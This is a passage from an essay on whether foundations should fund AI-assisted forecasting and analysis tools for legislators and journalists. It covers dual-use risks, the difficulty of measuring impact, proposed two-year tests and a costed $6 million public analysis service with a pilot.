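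Making the tools cheap and available to everyone would help, but Hadshar expects a gap to remain. Governments and large companies have better data, and they may keep the best models to themselves. They can also pay for millions of copies of an AI to work on one question. She therefore emphasises courts, legislatures and journalists. A public tool slightly worse than a hedge fund's may be enough for a reporter to notice that an official account doesn't make sense.

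Wide access also gives the tools to people with bad aims. A tool that helps citizens organise a protest might help plotters organise a coup, as Hadshar told 80,000 Hours. Forethought had a similar concern about coordination tools. Funders can reduce this risk by choosing tools that would be of little use to plotters, such as a service that checks public claims about AI companies. A general planning assistant might be very useful to them.

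Accurate beliefs don't always make people more careful, either. Suppose the US government thinks it is nine months ahead of China in AI and plans to spend six months on safety tests. It then learns from a better forecast that its lead is only two months, so it cancels most of the tests. The risk of misalignment rises even though the government correctly understood an accurate forecast. Hadshar notes that AI companies and the US government already pursue an advantage over their rivals, even though almost nobody wants extreme power concentration.

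Coordination tools are supposed to address this. If each country would slow down as long as the other did, a reliable way to verify a deal might help more than a better forecast. But verification is a different and harder project, and it needs both governments' cooperation. A funder who supports forecasting tools can't assume that someone else will build a verification system in time.

### Why the effects are so hard to measure

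Suppose a foundation gives a new analysis tool to an influential legislative committee. It guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance the committee will use the tool, a 40 per cent chance that using it will change an important belief, and a 30 per cent chance that the new belief will change a decision. Multiplying the three gives a 6 per cent chance that the tool changes a decision. If each guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.75 to 48 per cent.

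The changed decision also has to be better. If it lowers the risk 70 per cent of the time and raises it by the same amount otherwise, the expected benefit is 2.4 per cent of what a certain improvement would bring. If changed decisions lower the risk less than half the time, the tool does harm on average.

A small chance can still be worth paying for. If the decision mattered as much as $500 million of specialised work, a 2.4 per cent chance would be worth $12 million. But an applicant can make almost any project look good by supposing that it leads to a large enough decision, and no experiment will show that this was realistic.

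Other candidates are easier to test. Hired attackers can try to steal a model's weights, and auditors can count how many planted loyalties they find. Experiments on judgement mostly cover only the first steps by which a tool might lower risk. The facilitation experiment could compare 46 groups with 46 others because the researchers knew the right answer and could repeat the task. A foundation that helps one legislature has a single case, and nobody knows what the legislature would otherwise have done or which choice was correct. If officials act on a warning and prevent an attack, the forecast will even appear to have been wrong.

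### Results to look for within two years

A funder can't observe a lower risk of catastrophe in two years, but she can find out whether the earlier steps work. Four results seem worth paying for:

1. *Better answers to relevant questions.* Before the project starts, outsiders write 200 questions about AI policy that will have answers within 18 months, including conditional ones. They compare forecasts from people with the tool, people without it and the tool alone. Many of the conditional questions will lapse because their conditions never come true, so the list has to be long.

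2. *More errors caught.* Legislative staff receive 20 briefing papers, half of which contain a planted error. Staff with the tool should catch more errors without rejecting more true claims. A tool that makes everyone doubt everything would fail.

3. *Better recommendations.* Staff write down what they would recommend before they see the tool's analysis and again afterwards. Experts with different politics then judge which version is better, without knowing which came first.

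4. *Continued use.* The funder checks whether people still use the tool six months after the training ends, and whether they include small newsrooms as well as well-funded offices.

She should also test whether the tool steers people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to do this. It compares how people's views change after they chat with an AI to how views changed in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the same proposals with one another. Those polls aren't a perfect standard, since their participants could have been wrong too. But if a tool moves everyone in a direction that open discussion didn't, someone should find out why.

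### Five questions for a public analysis service

A foundation could use a two-year, $6 million grant to set up an AI-assisted analysis service for 60 legislative offices and newsrooms. Ten staff at $250,000 a year would cost $5 million, leaving $1 million for computing and outside testers. The staff would forecast the effects of proposed AI policies and check claims by companies and officials. Half of the offices, chosen at random, would start in the first year and the rest in the second, so that testers could compare the two groups.

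Someone who fears power concentration would probably like this service most, provided that neither an AI company nor the government controlled it. It should use models from several developers, because a single supplier could bias the answers. Someone who fears misalignment would want it to question developers' safety claims, but might doubt that legislators would act in time. For someone who fears bioterrorism, the service could show legislators why they should require companies to screen DNA orders, but it would not stop the four people in the rented laboratory unless legislators passed such a law.

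The service could do harm if it made a confident mistake and 60 offices repeated it. It could also reveal a weakness to attackers, or become so trusted that a government wanted to take it over. Publishing its sources and its record of past forecasts would reduce some of these risks, and a security expert should review anything related to weapons.

The service would match the equal split only if it did as much good against each danger as $2 million of specialised work. That is plausible for power concentration, because so few people work on it and Hadshar thinks better understanding is central. It could be true for misalignment, but nobody has evidence that legislators with better analysis make safer decisions about AI. It is least likely for misuse. A law requiring DNA screening might do far more good than $2 million of screening, but the foundation could pay for research on that law directly,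 without building a service and hoping that legislators choose that subject. The service therefore probably doesn't beat the split on every danger, but this conclusion is much less certain than the ones about security or evaluations, because so much depends on what the service's users decide.

A six-month pilot with 12 offices could test the early steps for about $400,000. If staff caught more planted errors and wrote better recommendations, the foundation would have good reason to pay for the full service, probably from its power concentration budget. If their forecasts improved but their recommendations stayed the same, more accurate tools wouldn't help much. The foundation should then find out what is stopping the staff from using what they know, or give the money to the specialists. The conclusion about misuse would change if several offices used the service to strengthen a screening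 bill that they would otherwise have ignored.
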